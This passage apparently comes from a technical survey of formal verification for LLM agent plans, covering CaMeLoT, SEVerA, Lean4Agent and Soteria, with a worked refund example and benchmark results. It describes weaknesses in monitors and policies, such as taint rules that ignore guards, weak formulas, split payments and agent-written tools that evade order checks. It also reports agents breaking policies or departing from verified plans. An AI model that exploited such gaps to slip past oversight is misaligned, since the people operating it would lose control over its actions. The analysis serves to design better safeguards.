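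Taint checks can also miss cases where tainted data decides which branch runs, because the published rules pass taint from values to other values but include no rule for guards. The plan that pays a vendor if an email seems urgent would therefore satisfy a taint policy on the payment's arguments.

The completion policy holds because all eight paths in the model, including the impossible ones, end in a refund. But policies of this type can wrongly fail when a plan has a loop. A Python loop that refunds every order in a finite list always ends, but CaMeLoT's model allows another pass after every pass, so it includes a run that never leaves the loop. AF(done), one of the policy patterns in the CaMeLoT paper, would then fail for a plan that always finishes.

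A fairness assumption could rule out that run. Magnago shows how to add one in nuXmv, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not mention one. The assumption would be justified for a loop over a list, but for a loop that waits for a manager, it would assume that the wait ends, which is what the shop wants to find out.

The "already called" facts can also make the model much larger. In the refund plan with 20 conditional steps, the first 19 guards each control a call to a different tool. If every tool has its own fact, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations at the last guard. Checking can still be fast, because nuXmv can store sets of states as decision diagrams, and a set that contains every combination has a tiny diagram. Clarke and colleagues also added a reduction to NuSMV, nuXmv's predecessor, that removes variables a requirement doesn't depend on. For the refund policy, that would remove all the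 facts except `asked`.

### What free choices preserve

Replacing guards with free choices gives an over-approximation. Grumberg (2022) explains in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* that such a model can raise false alarms, but that any requirement about all paths that holds in the model also holds in the real system.

This guarantee covers only what the model represents. CaMeLoT doesn't track who is allowed to read a value, for example, because that often depends on facts such as the guest list of a calendar event. CaMeL still has to check this at runtime and may stop a plan that CaMeLoT accepted.

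### Changing the plan or changing the model

Nikolaou and colleagues compare their repair loop to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method from 2000 that uses false alarms to improve a model. Both start from a counterexample but use it in almost opposite ways.

Abstraction refinement tests whether a counterexample is real and, if it isn't, refines the abstract model without changing the program. CaMeLoT skips this test and treats every counterexample as a real violation. The planning model then changes the plan, but the method of abstraction stays just as coarse.

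This works well when the violation is real. If a plan lacks an approval step, for example, the counterexample shows the planning model where to add one.

After a false alarm, the planning model has to repair a plan that isn't broken. As with Agentproof, adding a test of `asked` before the payment doesn't help. At least three other changes would satisfy the order policy:

| Change to the refund plan | Effect |
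|---|---|
| Request approval inside the last conditional step, directly before `refund_large` | the same calls, but the damage log comes before the request |
| Request approval for every order | customers wait for a manager even for a refund of 40 |
| Call `refund_small` for every order | large amounts may go out without approval |

The third change is worse than the original plan, but it passes the order and completion policies because neither restricts the amount. A language model might well choose the harmless first change, but the verifier's results can't guide that choice, because all three changes are equally good in a verification model without amounts.

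Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can block safe plans, but argue that this does little harm, often adding just one more round of repair. They seem right about the extra tokens, but they leave out the risk that the repaired plan is worse for the user.

The false alarm on path 8 would be easy to avoid. CaMeLoT could include the conditions from the plan's "if" statements in its model, as abstraction refinement often does from the start, or it could keep its simple model and check each counterexample with a solver before requesting a repair.

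The CaMeLoT paper gives no model-checking times or repair success rates. It states only that checking a realistic plan takes far fewer resources than running it. The best indirect evidence comes from *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar loop for groups of agents that share resources and exchange messages. A language model writes the coordination rules, a model checker looks for problems such as two agents waiting for each other forever, and the language model repairs the rules.

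Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks. Thirty passed at the first attempt, none needed more than four repairs, and every check took less than a minute, even with millions of states. Plans for a single agent should usually be easier to check. The repair figures are less transferable, because choices in TraceFix mostly represent decisions by language models, so treating them as unconstrained causes few false alarms. The verifier built by He and colleagues does keep the guards, and 65 of 68 plans passed it within eight retries when the planner could reuse verified sub-plans.

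### How often CaMeLoT and CaMeL agree

The first experiment measured how much of CaMeL's protection CaMeLoT can provide in advance. CaMeL has 28 security policies for the AgentDojo tools that have side effects. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of them completely in CTL, one partly and five not at all. Coverage was complete for banking and travel but included only three of the seven Slack policies. The remaining policies depend on facts that exist only at runtime.

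They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and no attacks. In this test, CaMeLoT could repair plans only to replace Python operations it doesn't support.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it did what the user wanted | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT's plan succeeded | 9 |
| Only CaMeL's plan succeeded | 7 |
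| Both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted | 22 |

Excluding the 22 tasks that failed under both systems, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75, or 79%. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to CaMeL's runtime checks, such as those on who may read a file. These checks can explain the nine tasks on which only CaMeLoT succeeded, but not the seven on which only CaMeL did. Six of those seven were in the Workspace suite, where CaMeLoT could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for only one of 14 tools, so excessive tainting is a likely cause.

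Losing those seven tasks is noticeable, since CaMeL completed only 49 in total. An agent that had to pass both checks would complete about 42, unless repair recovered some of the seven. Because there were no attacks, the 17 plans that both systems blocked were also attempts at legitimate tasks.

The experiment doesn't measure the false alarms that come from dropping guards. The 28 policies concern whether an argument is trusted at the moment of a call. An address taken from an email is tainted whichever branch led to the call, so impossible paths in the model rarely matter. They matter much more for policies about the order of calls, which AgentDojo doesn't include.

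### Seven unsafe plans in a security operations centre

The second experiment did test such policies. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan for an agent that responds to security alerts, seven rules, and one unsafe variant of the plan for each rule. The rules use two new operators. A[f U g] means that on every path, g eventually becomes true and f holds until then. AX f means that f holds in every possible next state.

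| Rule | Formula, with shortened names |
|---|---|
| Confirm the computer before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirm_called] |
| Get approval before any strong action | AG(strong_action ⇒ approval_called) |
| Isolation must happen | AF(isolate) |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| Do not isolate immediately after scanning attachments | AG(scan ⇒ AX ¬isolate) |
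| Open a ticket before isolation, escalation or an approval request | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) ⇒ ticket_called) |
| Do not block an address from an untrusted source | AG(block_ip ⇒ ¬ip_tainted) |

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracks only taint caught one, the plan that broke the last rule. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this because they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself from requests that invited mistakes, such as a request to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught all four unsafe plans, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

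The result confirms that CaMeLoT can express and check rules about whole runs. It is little evidence about branching, because the safe plan runs eight tool calls in a fixed order: get the alert, check the sender, scan the attachments, confirm the computer, open a ticket, request approval, isolate, resolve. With only one path, "on all paths" and "on some path" mean the same thing, and there are no guards to drop.

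A more realistic plan would run into trouble with these rules. The safe plan requests approval but isolates the computer whatever the answer is. Suppose somebody corrects this:

```
approved = request_ir_approval(incident=ticket)
if approved:
    isolate_host(hostname=confirmed)
```

The new plan breaks the rule that isolation must happen, because the agent doesn't isolate anything if the team refuses. A plan that closes the case when the alert turns out to be false would also break the rule, even though closing such cases is half of the job Nikolaou and colleagues describe for this agent. The rule makes sense only for an alert already known to be real.

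Another weakness of the scanning rule is that AX refers to the next state of the model, which isn't necessarily the next tool call. If each assignment gets its own state, as the paper's description suggests, a plan could satisfy the rule by setting an unused variable between the scan and the isolation. A planning model that revises the plan only to remove the counterexample could make this change by accident.

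### Requirements from the user's request

A plan can obey every policy and still not do what the user asked. CaMeLoT therefore has an optional step that extracts requirements from the request and checks the plan against them too.

The language model states each policy by filling in one of ten fixed forms, such as "tool b is allowed only after tool a" or "only these side effects may occur". Ordinary code then rejects any form that names an unknown tool and translates the others into CTL.

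Conditional requests need particular care. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to look through recent transactions and, if something seems suspicious, to change the password. There are two obvious ways to formalise this:

- AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ AF(call_update_password)): after reading the transactions, the agent must change the password on every path.
- AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ EF(call_update_password)): after reading the transactions, the agent must still be able to change the password on some path.

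A correct plan has a branch where nothing is suspicious and the agent doesn't change the password. The AF version would reject this plan, and the repair loop would push the planning model towards changing the password every time. CaMeLoT therefore uses the EF version, which requires only that the change remain possible.

The drawback is that the requirement becomes very weak. A plan that always changes the password satisfies it, and so does a plan with the guard reversed, which changes the password only if nothing is suspicious. The user actually needs "if suspicious, then eventually changed", which a model without guards can't express.

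Free choices are also less safe here than for the other policies. Grumberg's guarantee applies to requirements about all paths, but an EF requirement needs only one path that satisfies it. Suppose a plan changes the password only if an amount is both above 500 and below 100. No data can reach this branch, but the model treats it as possible, so the requirement passes. For EF requirements, the over-approximation can therefore hide a fault instead of raising a false alarm.

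Failures are also harder to repair. Magnago points out that no single run can show that something is impossible. If a plan fails EF(call_update_password), nuXmv therefore can't return a path showing the planning model where the plan went wrong.

Nikolaou and colleagues evaluated the extraction in three ways. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions with side effects in 85 (88%). The total rises to 88 tasks if actions correctly identified as conditional also count. The model did worst on the banking tasks, with 12 of 16 correct. These figures measure only which actions the model listed, not whether it ordered them correctly.

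They also compared the fixed forms with letting language models write CTL directly. GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were all valid on only 12 of the 97 tasks. It often failed because it invented names for facts. Claude Haiku 4.5's formulas were all valid on 96 tasks, against 97 with the fixed forms, so the forms made almost no difference to validity for a capable model. The fixed forms guarantee that a formula is well formed whichever model proposes it, but they don't guarantee that it expresses what the user meant.

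Finally, they wrote 20 pairs of plans by hand, each with one correct plan and one that violated the user's request or a policy. The extracted formulas blocked all 20 violations and accepted all 20 correct plans. Six of the pairs tested whether something was possible, and only two of these used the form for conditional requests. Since they designed each pair around one of the ten forms, the perfect score shows that the translation and the checker work on clear cases. It doesn't indicate how often CaMeLoT would accept a plan with a subtler mistake, such as a reversed guard.

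## March–November 2026: Proofs that take the branch conditions into account

CaMeLoT leaves the guards out of its model, which causes a bigger problem than the false alarm on path 8. Suppose the shop adopts the stricter policy that a manager must say yes before any large refund. In a correct plan, only a guard on the manager's answer prevents a large refund after a "no". A verifier that assumes the plan can take either branch regardless of the answer has to reject every plan that can make a large refund, including the correct ones.

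Three systems from 2026 keep the branch conditions in their proofs. Two of them use Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer specifies what each procedure requires and guarantees, and a built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. Meijer had suggested Dafny for agent workflows in 2025, and Dantas and colleagues describe a line of work in which a language model writes both Dafny code and the annotations needed to prove it correct.

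### What can a proof assume about a language model's answer?

A guard often tests a language model's output, such as its judgement of whether a complaint is about damage. Nobody can prove in advance what the model will answer. The first two systems deal with this in opposite ways.

In March, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, had a planning model write the whole agent as a Dafny program. The user supplies a precondition Φ and a postcondition Ψ, and Dafny has to prove that

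for every input x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)),

where f(x) is what the program returns. The proof covers every path that ends in a `return` and uses the guards along the way. One of their programs begins by returning 0 if its input is 0 or less, so on the remaining path the verifier can assume that the input is positive.

The program may call a language model only through a wrapper:

1. The wrapper asks the model for an answer and tests it against a contract, such as "the answer is 'damaged' or 'undamaged'".
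2. If the answer fails, the wrapper lists the failed conditions and asks again. In the experiments it took up to five answers.
3. If all of them fail, the wrapper runs a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract. Here the fallback could simply return "undamaged".

The result meets the contract whatever the model does, even if someone later retrains the model. But a program must be able to check the contract, so the contract can require, for example, that an answer be one of two words, but not that it be the correct one. The proof also assumes that the user described the ordinary tools correctly and that these tools always finish and have no side effects.

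SEVerA was tested on customer-service tasks, where actions such as refunds have side effects. The postcondition requires Agent-C, an existing checker, to accept each proposed tool call given the calls so far. The proof therefore covers the program that proposes the calls, but the sequence of calls is still determined at runtime. With the small model Qwen3-8B, SEVerA's agent completed 20 of 38 airline tasks and a hand-written agent using Agent-C completed 15, both without breaking a rule. The model alone broke rules in 68% of the tasks.

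*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) represents workflows in the proof checker Lean. Each step lists the conditions it needs and the conditions it should establish. Conditional steps have guarantees for each branch, and loops have invariants. Lean checks that earlier steps establish the conditions each step needs. In one example, a step expects data with the fields `passages` and `summary`, but the step that produces the data gives it only one field, `snippets`. The check finds the mismatch before any model runs.

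These proofs assume that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that meets its postconditions. This assumption, named LLMExec, formally requires only that such a result exists. The step "ask the manager for approval", with the postcondition "the manager has approved", would satisfy it because managers sometimes approve. The proof would then treat approval as certain. That is acceptable for finding steps that don't fit together, which is Lean4Agent's purpose, but not for proving that a safety policy holds. After a run, another part of the system checks whether the assumption held, sometimes by asking a language model.

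Wang and colleagues tested whether workflows that pass the check also work better. Averaged over five models, passing workflows solved 58.3% of 50 hard programming problems, and failing ones solved 43.5%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each comparison involved only three passing and three failing workflows, and neither measured whether agents avoided forbidden actions.

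### The refund plan with its guards

Soteria, which He and colleagues presented in November, proves policies about the whole sequence of calls. A language model writes the plan in a small Python-like language, and the plan forms a guarded transition system. Its states are the stages of the task. Each transition between states has a guard and makes at most one tool call. In slightly simplified notation, the refund plan needs four states and an end:

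```
GET:     order = call(get_order, id)              goto FIRST

FIRST:   if order.amount > 500:
             ok = call(request_approval, order)   goto DAMAGE
         else:                                    goto DAMAGE

DAMAGE:  if order.damaged:
             call(log_damage, order)              goto LAST
         else:                                    goto LAST

LAST:    if order.amount > 500:
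             call(refund_large, order)            goto DONE
         else:
             call(refund_small, order)            goto DONE

accepting: DONE
```

For each state s, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that can be true when a run arrives there. Following a transition adds two things to it, the guard and the guarantee in the tool's contract:

Σ(s) ∧ guard ∧ guarantee.

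Where several transitions lead into the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". Let α be the amount, and let `asked` mean that the agent has called `request_approval`. Leaving out the facts that don't matter here, the proof goes as follows:

| Point in the plan | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|
| On arrival at FIRST | ¬asked |
| On arrival at DAMAGE | (α > 500 ∧ asked) ∨ (α ≤ 500 ∧ ¬asked) |
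| On arrival at LAST | the same |
| At LAST, after the guard α > 500 | α > 500 ∧ asked |

The damage step doesn't change the formula, because "damaged" and "not damaged" cancel out where the branches meet. The last guard contradicts the second half of the formula, so `asked` must be true when the agent calls `refund_large`, and path 8 causes no alarm.

Joining the branches loses no information, as with merged states in symbolic execution, and the verifier needs one formula per state instead of one per path. The formulas can still be hard to solve, and Soteria limits the solver to ten seconds per state.

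In earlier versions of this proof, the contract for `log_damage` had to guarantee that the call leaves the amount unchanged. Soteria doesn't need this guarantee, because `order` is a variable of the plan and only an assignment can change it. However, the proof applies only to the plan's stored copy of the order. If a colleague corrects the amount from 450 to 520 in the shop's database, the plan continues with 450. If the plan reads the order a second time, the verifier reports the violation, as symbolic execution did.

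### Valid inputs, dead branches and missing cases

Soteria also uses these formulas to look for three kinds of mistake that no policy about the order of calls would reveal:

| Check | Condition | A mistake it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | Σ(s) and the guard imply the tool's precondition | the plan calls `refund_small` for 620, but the tool accepts at most 500 |
| No dead branches | some data satisfies Σ(s) | the agent enters a state only if the amount is above 500 and below 100 |
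| No missing cases | Σ(s) implies that at least one guard is true | the guards are `> 500` and `< 500`, so an order of exactly 500 gets stuck |

The worst "repair" that could satisfy CaMeLoT is to give a small refund for every order. The first check would reject it, as long as somebody has written the limit of 500 into the contract for `refund_small`.

The second check applies to states, not paths, so the refund plan can pass it despite having four impossible paths. The check also exempts end states, so an author can add a defensive test that stops the plan if approval is missing, even if no order ever triggers the stop.

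The third check and a ban on cycles together ensure that every run reaches an end state if the tools return and the agent follows the plan. That state may be a halting one, so the customer isn't guaranteed a refund.

### Recording the calls in the proof

The fact `asked` in the proof above is shorthand. To express policies about any sequence of calls, Soteria adds three kinds of record that exist only inside the proof. A step counter goes up by one after each action. A call log for each tool named in a policy stores the step, arguments and result of every call. A provenance map lists, for each variable, the tools whose results contributed to its current value.

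For a damaged order of 620, the first two work like this:

| Step | Call | Entry in a call log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_order` | none, since the policy doesn't mention this tool |
| 1 | `request_approval` | step 1, the order, the manager's answer |
| 2 | `log_damage` | none |
| 3 | `refund_large` | step 3, the order, the tool's reply |

The refund policy becomes the assertion that for every entry in the log of `refund_large`, the log of `request_approval` has an entry with a lower step number. For small orders, the `refund_large` log is empty, so the assertion holds trivially. For large orders, the request has step 1 and the payment has step 2 or 3, depending on the damage. clauz3 lacked this ordering information, so it could prove that an approval request happens somewhere in the run but not that it comes before the payment.

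The verifier places the assertion at every end state. Checking only the end states is enough because log entries are never removed, so a forbidden payment made mid-run is still on record at the end. The assertion must cover halting states as well as accepting ones, because otherwise a plan could pay without approval, stop with an error and still pass verification.

A finished log also shows whether a required event occurred. For the rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, the assertion requires an entry for the read with a *higher* step number than the write. Liveness properties need no special treatment, because every run of a plan without cycles is finite.

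The provenance map is used to check policies about where a value came from, such as a rule that a refund amount must depend on a reservation lookup. If a plan computes `total = order.amount + postage`, the entry for `total` includes `get_order`. If the plan sets `total = 900`, the entry is empty, so the policy fails.

However, the map records only the tool's name, not the individual call. Suppose an agent looks up orders 17 and 18, then refunds order 17 with the amount of order 18. This seems to pass under the published encoding, since the agent looked up order 17 and the amount came from a lookup. Guards also add nothing to the map, so if an email decides whether a payment happens, the map does not record that influence. Neither weakness affected Soteria's results, because none of the 98 policies listed for the experiments uses the map.

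### Requesting approval and receiving it

Because a call log stores results, a policy can require a particular answer, as the airline's cancellation policy does. The stricter refund policy has the same form:

∀c : refund_large. ∃c′ : request_approval. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.order = c.order ∧ c′.result = true

The plan above breaks this policy, because it stores the manager's answer in `ok` and never looks at it. The author can repair it by setting `ok` to false for small orders and changing the last state:

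```
LAST:    if ok:
             call(refund_large, order)            goto DONE
         elif order.amount > 500:                 goto REFUSED
         else:
             call(refund_small, order)            goto DONE

halting: REFUSED
```

On arrival at LAST, the verifier now knows that

(α > 500 ∧ ok = the manager's answer) ∨ (α ≤ 500 ∧ ok = false).

The guard `ok` excludes the second half, and in the first half it implies that the manager's answer is true. The log therefore contains a request for this order with the result "true", as the policy requires. Without the guard, nothing in the proof would connect the payment to the answer.

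Most real rules seem closer to this version than to the simple one. The airline allows a cancellation only if the booking is at most 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or the passenger has insurance. Each of these facts comes from the result of an earlier call.

Soteria's plans can also call a language model, for example to choose among suitable flights. The plan sets a condition on the answer, such as that every chosen flight has enough seats. Like Lean4Agent's proofs, the proof assumes that the answer meets this condition, but the agent also checks it at runtime. If the model's answers repeatedly fail this check, the run stops, whereas SEVerA would continue with its fallback.

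### Sub-plans and the ban on cycles

Domains such as airline bookings consist largely of standard procedures, so He and colleagues prepare a library of sub-plans for them. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once. A larger plan then calls the sub-plan like a tool, with one branch for success and one for a safe refusal, and the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract.

This made a considerable difference to the language model that writes the plans. He and colleagues compared planning with and without the library on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries:

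| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a plan | 11 states | 8 states |
| Plans that passed at the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Plans that passed within the retries | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |

Without sub-plans, the model often had to redesign a plan to satisfy a policy and failed again. With them, most remaining failures were syntax errors, which are easier to correct. The comparison does not count the work of building the library, which He and colleagues did with help from a language model and repeated verification.

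Policies that involve more than one plan are harder to check this way. Under one airline rule, an agent that looks up a reservation must check for flown flights before transferring the customer to a human. Soteria verifies each plan against its own log, so if a sub-plan does the lookup and the larger plan does the transfer, neither log contains both calls. The proof could then miss a violation unless the sub-plan's contract mentions the lookup. The runtime monitor checks the whole run and would catch the violation.

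Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, because it can compute a state's formula only after the formulas of all states that lead to it. A plan to try reaching a manager up to ten times would need ten copies of the attempt, and a plan to wait without limit can't be written. Processing a list doesn't require a cycle, because the plan language has a separate `for_each` action. Conversations don't require one either, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

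### 207 tasks without a recorded violation

The main experiment used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and documents. He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives: no protection, NeMo Guardrails (a language model judges each call), AgentSpec (a monitor with fixed rules) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (a monitor with pre- and postconditions). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any policy.

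Soteria's agents broke no policy with any of the four language models. No alternative achieved this, and the best result for any of them was 93% of tasks without a violation. The table shows the success rate of the best alternative in each case, followed by Soteria's:

| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
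| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Part of the gain comes from how the experiment defines success. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec completed as many airline tasks as Soteria (60%), but broke a policy in some of them. In other cases the plan clearly helped the agent finish. Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one. It often collected all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified the next call, it always made the change.

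Soteria did poorly on Toolathlon, succeeding on only 8 of 43 tasks even with Opus. The unprotected Opus agent completed 13, though only 5 of those without a violation. With Haiku, Soteria completed 4 tasks and the unprotected agent completed 7. He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off, which fits the airline and retail results but not the Toolathlon results.

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the unprotected agent, mainly because it makes a new plan at every turn. An airline task cost $0.13 instead of $0.02 with Gemini, and $0.80 instead of $0.32 with Opus. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria cost less than the unprotected agent on those tasks with all four models because its agents wasted fewer steps.

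Most of these figures come from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in safety remained, with Soteria again having no violations and AgentSpec averaging 4.4 per run.

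### Why verified plans still led to violations

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
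| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification by itself prevented only three violations with each model. The runtime monitor brought the number to zero.

This doesn't mean that the proofs were wrong. When no plan passes within the retry limit, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one, so some runs began without a complete proof. More importantly, the agent, a language model, doesn't have to follow the plan. Soteria shows it the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but the model can still call any tool.

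The second cause is probably the larger one. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini failed to produce a verified plan in only 3 of 68 planning turns, but without the monitor it broke a policy in 10 of the 50 tasks. (The planning figures come from runs with the monitor on, so the comparison is rough.)

The monitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run and tests the resulting record against the policies. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation without first checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent then runs the check and tries again. Because the values are known by then, the monitor needs no solver. The median step took about 1 second instead of 2.5, since the agent made fewer bad calls that it had to recover from.

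Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't allow at that point. The agent therefore can't respond to a harmless extra request, such as looking up a second reservation. The Soteria paper reports no results for this mode, although they would have been the fairest test of what verification achieves alone. CaMeL keeps the agent on its plan by running the plan's code in an ordinary interpreter, so no language model can skip a step.

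The experiment also did not test the monitor with an *unverified* plan. Verification let GPT-5.4-mini complete one more task in 50 and Gemini none, while the monitor let them complete 5 and 12 more, respectively. A verified plan may well help an agent recover after the monitor has blocked a call, as He and colleagues argue, but an unverified plan might have helped almost as much. Their results are good evidence that combining a plan with a monitor helps, but weak evidence that verifying the plan does.

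The absence of violations also depends on the policies, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. A language model drafted these formulas from the written rules and people checked them, which took a few hours per benchmark. While auditing the results, He and colleagues still found policies they had encoded wrongly or left out, and corrected the set.

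At least one of the published formulas is still weaker than the rule it formalizes. The airline compensates passengers $100 each for a cancelled flight and $50 each for a delayed one. The formulas require a cancelled or delayed flight and one of these two amounts, but they don't connect the amount to the reason. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay, and both the verifier and the monitor would accept it.

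## 2025–2026: What verification assumes about tools, data and policies

An agent can follow a verified plan exactly and still pay out money it shouldn't. The proof of the refund plan relies on several assumptions about the shop's tools, records and rules, any of which may be false.

### Tools that break their contracts

Suppose an update makes `get_order` return the amount as text, with a dot as the thousands separator. An order of 1,200 arrives as "1.200", and the program converts it to the number 1.2. The agent treats the order as small and skips the approval request. If `refund_small` looks up the price itself, it then refunds the full 1,200.

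The usual remedy is to check each result before any guard uses it. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) combines checks on the finished workflow with runtime checks that tool inputs and outputs have the declared form. It also converts text to numbers automatically where that seems appropriate, which is convenient but could hide this fault. A stricter check would require the amount to be a number and to equal the sum of the item prices.

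Such a check also makes the proof stronger, because the verifier can rely on the tool's guarantee whatever the tool does. Like SEVerA's contracts for language models, the check works only for guarantees that a program can test. A check on the result alone cannot establish, for example, that the amount is what the customer paid.

When a tool takes an action, checking its result may be too late. If `refund_small` times out, the agent can't tell whether the money has been sent. Retrying may pay the customer twice, but giving up may leave the customer without a refund. A better tool accepts a request number and ignores a second call with the same number, so the agent can safely retry.

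### Data that changes between the guard and the action

Soteria's proof applies to the plan's stored copy of an order, but the order may have since changed in the shop's database. Suppose a customer requests the same refund twice, and two agents pick up the requests. Both read that the shop has not yet refunded the order, and both pay. Each plan is correct on its own, but together they break the rule of one refund per order.

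Reading the order again just before the payment shortens the gap without closing it. The Remote Agent got stuck in space because of a gap of this kind. To close it, the guard and the action have to become one atomic step, which no other process can interrupt. For example, the database could keep a version number for each order:

```
result = refund_if_unchanged(order, version=7)
if result == "changed":
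    stop("order has changed")
```

The tool compares the version and pays in one step. The first agent's payment raises the version to 8, so the second agent's call pays nothing and returns "changed". The tool's contract now guarantees that it pays only if the stored copy's version matches the real record's at that moment, and the verifier can use this guarantee in its proof.

### Guards that rest on a model's judgement

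Suppose the shop exempts damaged goods from approval and uses a language model to decide, from the customer's message, whether an item is damaged. The verifier considers both possible answers. The plan passes because the agent pays at once only if the model answers "damaged" and otherwise asks the manager. But if a customer falsely claims that an order for 620 is damaged and the model answers "damaged", the agent pays without approval.

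The proof established

paid without approval ⇒ the model answered "damaged",

but the shop wanted

paid without approval ⇒ the item was damaged.

No analysis of the plan can close this gap, but the shop could cap unapproved damage refunds at 2,000 a day, which limits the loss however often the model is wrong. If several guards need the same judgement, the plan should get it from the model once and store it, so that every guard uses the same answer.

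Ordinary code should also make every decision it can. Nguyen's *VerAct* found that having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly through confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). When a separate symbolic program checked the actions a model proposed, the system completed 80.1% of tasks without breaking a constraint, over 28,080 episodes with four models. Such a program can easily check dates and sums, but it can't judge whether a complaint is honest.

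### Plans that change during execution

Suppose the manager replies "offer a voucher first", which the plan's author didn't foresee, and the language model writes new steps. The proof covered only the old plan, and none of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed gives advance guarantees for such changes. Their systematic search ended on 29 May 2026, and a repeated search in September found 11 eligible studies missing from the review. CaMeLoT and Soteria appeared even later, but both can check only a complete plan.

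One of their proposals is incremental checking, in which the verifier adds new steps to its graph as they appear and checks only the additions. For policies about the order of calls, it doesn't need to recheck the past, because the state of the policy automaton summarises it. If τ is the run so far, q₀ the automaton's first state and δ its transition function, the verifier searches the new steps from

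q = δ(q₀, τ).

After the agent calls `get_order` and `request_approval`, q is "asked", so verification passes for a new ending that offers a voucher and calls `refund_large` if the customer declines. If the agent had changed its plan before requesting approval, q would be "not asked" and the same ending would fail.

The guarantee covers only the steps that already exist. If the model adds steps one at a time, the verifier checks each one as it is added, which in effect makes it a monitor.

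The other proposal by Dantas and colleagues, pre-verified templates, resembles the way a compiler checks generic code once for many types. A template of the refund plan could replace 500 with a parameter L, and the proof would work for every L as long as both guards use the same value. If the first guard used 500 and the last used 400, an order of 450 would get a large refund without approval, so the check that a new plan fits the template has to compare the two limits.

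A template may also leave out whole steps for the model to fill in later. Pact (short for "Programmatic Agent Control Types"), a programming language for agent workflows from June 2026, is designed for this. While a Pact program runs, a language model can produce new data types, sub-workflows and policies. Pact checks each one against the surrounding program as soon as the model generates it, which its designers call lazy or gradual validation. A recovery mechanism helps long tasks continue after an error. Compared with programs that rely on assertions, it reduced the model's output to nearly a third and halved the running time.

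*LACUNA* (2026) takes a similar approach in Scala. A program marks a gap and the type of result it needs, the model writes code for the gap, and the compiler checks that code in its context before it runs.

Types can enforce the refund policy as well as describe data. Suppose `refund_large` requires a value of type `Approval`, and only `request_approval` can create one. Then code that makes a large refund without requesting approval doesn't compile, even if the model writes it at runtime. The type has to include the order, or the agent could use an approval for order 17 on order 18.

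*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) extends this argument to whole systems. If a language enforces a property for all well-typed programs, and all generated code must pass the type check, the property also holds for any agents that the generated code starts. The surrounding control flow and retry logic must be in the same language, because code outside it could bypass the check.

Agents may even write their own tools. *L3M* (2026) allows this but limits each new tool to the permissions the agent already has, so an agent that couldn't send money before still can't. Permission limits aren't enough to enforce a policy about the order of calls. If the agent writes a tool called `settle_case` that calls `refund_large`, the policy automaton has to receive both calls.

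### Policies that don't mean what the shop meant

The shop wants a manager to approve refunds above 500, so its policy restricts `refund_large`. If `refund_small` accepts partial amounts, a plan could comply with the policy and still refund an order of 900 without a manager's approval, in two payments of 450. A better policy would limit the total refunded on each order.

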